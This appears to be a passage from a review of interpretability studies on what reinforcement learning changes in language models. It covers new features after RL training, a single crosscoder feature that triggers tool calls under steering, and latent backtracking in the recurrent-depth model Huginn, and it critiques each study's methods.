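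Other results in the paper make the count of new features hard to interpret. The researchers also trained the model separately on easy, medium and hard problems, where the hard ones were those the base model had failed in all eight attempts. They then looked for features that rose in only one of these runs, and found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard. Yet training on hard problems barely improved average accuracy, from 30.9% to 31.9%, while training on medium problems raised it to 38.1%. A few of the 35 features promote words used in proofs, such as "implies" and "assume", but the researchers think the features that promote rare words are probably statistical artefacts.

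The run was also very short. Its 58 steps, each with 128 problems and eight answers per problem, produced about 59,000 answers, roughly a ninetieth of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. Shi and colleagues trained for one pass through their 47,000 problems. It would be surprising to find many new concepts after 58 steps, so finding few or none in such runs is weak evidence of what might form in a large model after months of training.

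### One feature for calling tools

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, report a large effect from steering. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. They used Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder design, which reserves some features for the trained model and some for the base model, and shares the rest.

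Increasing one of the trained model's reserved features raised the share of answers that called a suitable tool by 65 percentage points. The test used only 40 prompts, and the 95% interval runs from 48 to 82 points. A standard crosscoder could produce a similar gain, but its best result required steering 33 features. A single feature also had a large effect at seven of the nine layers tested, so the result isn't specific to one layer.

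The most influential feature seems to detect the layout of a tool call, including its opening marker and the response that follows. In a printed example, the trained model responds without steering by requesting more details from the user. With steering, it generates a request the user never made, to split a list of five numbers into chunks of two, and then a correctly formatted call to do so. The scoring counts this as a success because the call names one of the available tools. Steering evidently makes the model more likely to call a tool, whether or not the user has requested something that requires one.

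The feature's label also doesn't show that the base model lacked it. The crosscoder sets the base model's vector to zero for every reserved feature, so the relative-norm score is 1 by design. The researchers also steered only the trained model with this feature. To show that the feature was new, they would have to search the base model for the same direction using a method that could find it there.

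Some of their results suggest that the base model already had part of the ability. When they passed its activations through the crosscoders without any steering, it named a suitable tool in 6.8% of cases on average, up from zero, though never in the required format. This may mean that some of the knowledge lies in shared features, but the crosscoders had also learned from the trained model and could have carried information from it to the base model. Passing the trained model's activations through the crosscoders raised its success rate from 19% to about 50%, so this measure of tool use can change greatly even without deliberate steering.

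Shportko and colleagues say they measured how readily the models call tools, and they don't claim that the base model lacked this ability. They also didn't try to find the prompt that would bring out the base model's best performance. The study shows that one direction is enough to trigger a trained habit, which would be useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't establish where that direction came from.

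### Backtracking without words

Several features in the last two studies respond to fixed wording, such as the phrase before an answer or the marker before a tool call. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* shows that a model can change course without any such wording. The model in that study, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats the same four layers before it writes anything, a design called recurrent depth.

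Huginn's developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so its final layers can turn the activations into an answer after any repetition. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* uses this to track the model's preferred answer over 30 repetitions, on 260 multiple-choice questions with the options in 25 different orders. The model reversed its preference in about a third of cases. These reversals changed the answer it would have given if stopped at that point, so identifying them did not depend on an observer's interpretation of its text.

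The researchers also varied the difficulty of each question by changing only the wrong options. The model took 54% more steps to settle when those options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When the researchers removed the correct answer, the model's probabilities stayed spread across the options through all 30 repetitions. How long the model took therefore depended on the problem, but a reversal might still be just a slow calculation that gives a poor answer until it is nearly finished.

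The experiment didn't reward correct answers, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds. But it does show that word counts can miss backtracking, since Ward and colleagues' count of "wait" and "hmm" would have recorded none in Huginn. To find out whether reward creates the process, researchers would have to track a base model's preferred answer through a problem in the same way, before and after training, regardless of the words it writes.
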